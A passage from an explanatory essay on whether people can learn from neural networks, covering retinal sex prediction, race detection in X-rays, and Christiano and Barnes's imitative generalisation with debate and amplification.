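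Maps of this kind show which areas matter to a network but not which features of those areas matter, and the altered photographs can be interpreted in different ways. Delavari and colleagues therefore used both only as a source of ideas. They listed 14 possible differences and measured each in 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again in another 400 photographs. Men's retinal vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more junctions, and covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The area around the disc was also darker in men.

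In the teaching experiment, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs tried to pick the man's eye in each of 100 pairs of photographs. Before training, the ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, so neither group did measurably better than guessing. Training took about 15 minutes and was a short presentation on the differences followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback.

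The ophthalmologists then improved by 2.63 standard deviations. If the unit is the spread of their scores before training, which was 6.5 percentage points, their average rose to about 69%. Pairs are easier to judge than single photographs, and under standard assumptions 69% on pairs corresponds to about 64% on single photographs, compared with 54% in Dieck and colleagues' quiz. Everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the stated differences from that of feedback on examples.

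An AUC also measures accuracy on pairs, so we can compare it with people's scores, although the photographs may differ. Delavari and colleagues' own network had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two sets of test photographs, so the trained ophthalmologists may have roughly matched it. But its development set contained only 4,746 photographs, whereas the network described in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* was trained on 84,743 and had an AUC of 0.93. People who had learned the five differences were still 24 to 28 percentage points behind that network and Poplin's.

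The study also leaves open whether the network uses those five differences between men's and women's eyes. The network's behaviour suggested where to look for them, and measurements on new photographs confirmed that they exist. To test whether the network uses them, someone would have to alter only the vessels or only the brightness around the disc in a photograph and run the network again.

### Race from X-rays

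Researchers at least found something to teach in the case of the retina, but Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) did not in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images and obtained AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, including chest X-rays from hospitals the networks had not trained on. Radiologists do no better than chance at this, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, not a biological one, so there was no particular reason to expect a single anatomical sign of it.

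They tested the obvious candidates one at a time. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54 and a patient's recorded diseases at most 0.61, while age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. When they clipped the brightest pixels to remove information about bone density, the networks still scored about 0.95. When they balanced the diseases across groups in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.75. This drop may mean that disease matters more than the other tests suggest, or it may have happened because balancing left fewer images to train on.

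The researchers also failed to trace the information to one location in the image. When they divided each image into nine parts, the networks usually did almost as well with a single part as with the whole. Covering the regions that saliency maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but not below 0.67. Some networks trained on images filtered to keep only fine detail still performed well when the radiologists on the team could not tell that the images were X-rays.

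An instruction sheet like the one for chicks gives a place to look and a shape to look for. Gichoya and colleagues could identify neither, so they had no rule to teach. The information may consist of many faint differences spread over the whole image. A program can add these up, but a list of them might not help a person who cannot see any of them. The researchers were mainly concerned that a diagnostic network could use a patient's race without its developers noticing, and that the developers would not know which part of the image to remove to prevent it.

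### Imitative generalisation

In these studies, people trained a network first and looked for a teachable rule afterwards. Paul Christiano proposed reversing the order in a 2020 post, *Learning the prior*, and Beth Barnes developed the idea in 2021 under the name imitative generalisation. The method searches for written guidelines that let people label images well, so the guidelines are the result of training. People also apply the guidelines, whereas in a concept bottleneck model people choose the concepts and a network applies them.

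If *z* is a set of guidelines, the program looks for the *z* that maximises

$$\log P_H(z)+\sum_i \log P_H(y_i\mid x_i,z).$$

The first term measures how plausible people find the guidelines before seeing any labels. The second measures the probability that people following the guidelines assign to the correct label *y<sub>i</sub>* for each image *x<sub>i</sub>*. People then use the best guidelines to label new images, and a second network learns to imitate their answers so that people don't have to label every image.

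Barnes's main example is dog breeds. Suppose every husky in the labelled photographs stands on snow, while the new photographs show huskies on grass. An ordinary network may learn to detect snow. The guideline "if there is snow, it is a husky" also fits the labelled photographs, but people find it implausible because they know that a breed does not depend on the ground under the dog. A guideline about large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves fits too, and people find it far more plausible.

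But people's sense of what is plausible must outweigh the labels. Snow is easy to spot, so people might give the correct label a probability of 0.95 with the snow rule and 0.90 with the description of the dog. Over 100 photographs, the snow rule's advantage is (0.95/0.90)<sup>100</sup>, or about 220. The program will choose the snow rule unless people consider the description of the dog more than 220 times as plausible. With 1,000 photographs, the advantage is about 10<sup>23</sup>. More data of the same kind therefore makes the wrong guideline harder to reject.

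A more basic worry is that guidelines good enough to match a network might be too long to use. A page of guidelines was enough for the common types of chick, but a list of five differences between retinas did not bring people close to the best networks. Guidelines that did match them might run to millions of words. They might also just be the network's arithmetic written out, which would teach people nothing about eyes.

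Christiano and Barnes address the problem of length by having a trained model stand in for the text and answer questions about any part of it, so nobody has to read the whole thing. People would check the model's answers through debate, as in the game with six pixels, or through amplification, in which a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them to copies of the model. If guidelines merely copy out a network, people can give the unexplained arithmetic a low plausibility, although the program may then end up with guidelines that fit the labels less well.

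With this help, people could use guidelines that no one could memorise. But someone who has to consult a model about every photograph has not acquired the skill as the chick novices did, and the labels are only as good as the model's answers. People can check an argument about whether a bead is round by looking at the bead, but they cannot check a claim this way when it concerns a pattern they cannot see, such as the faint differences in the X-rays.
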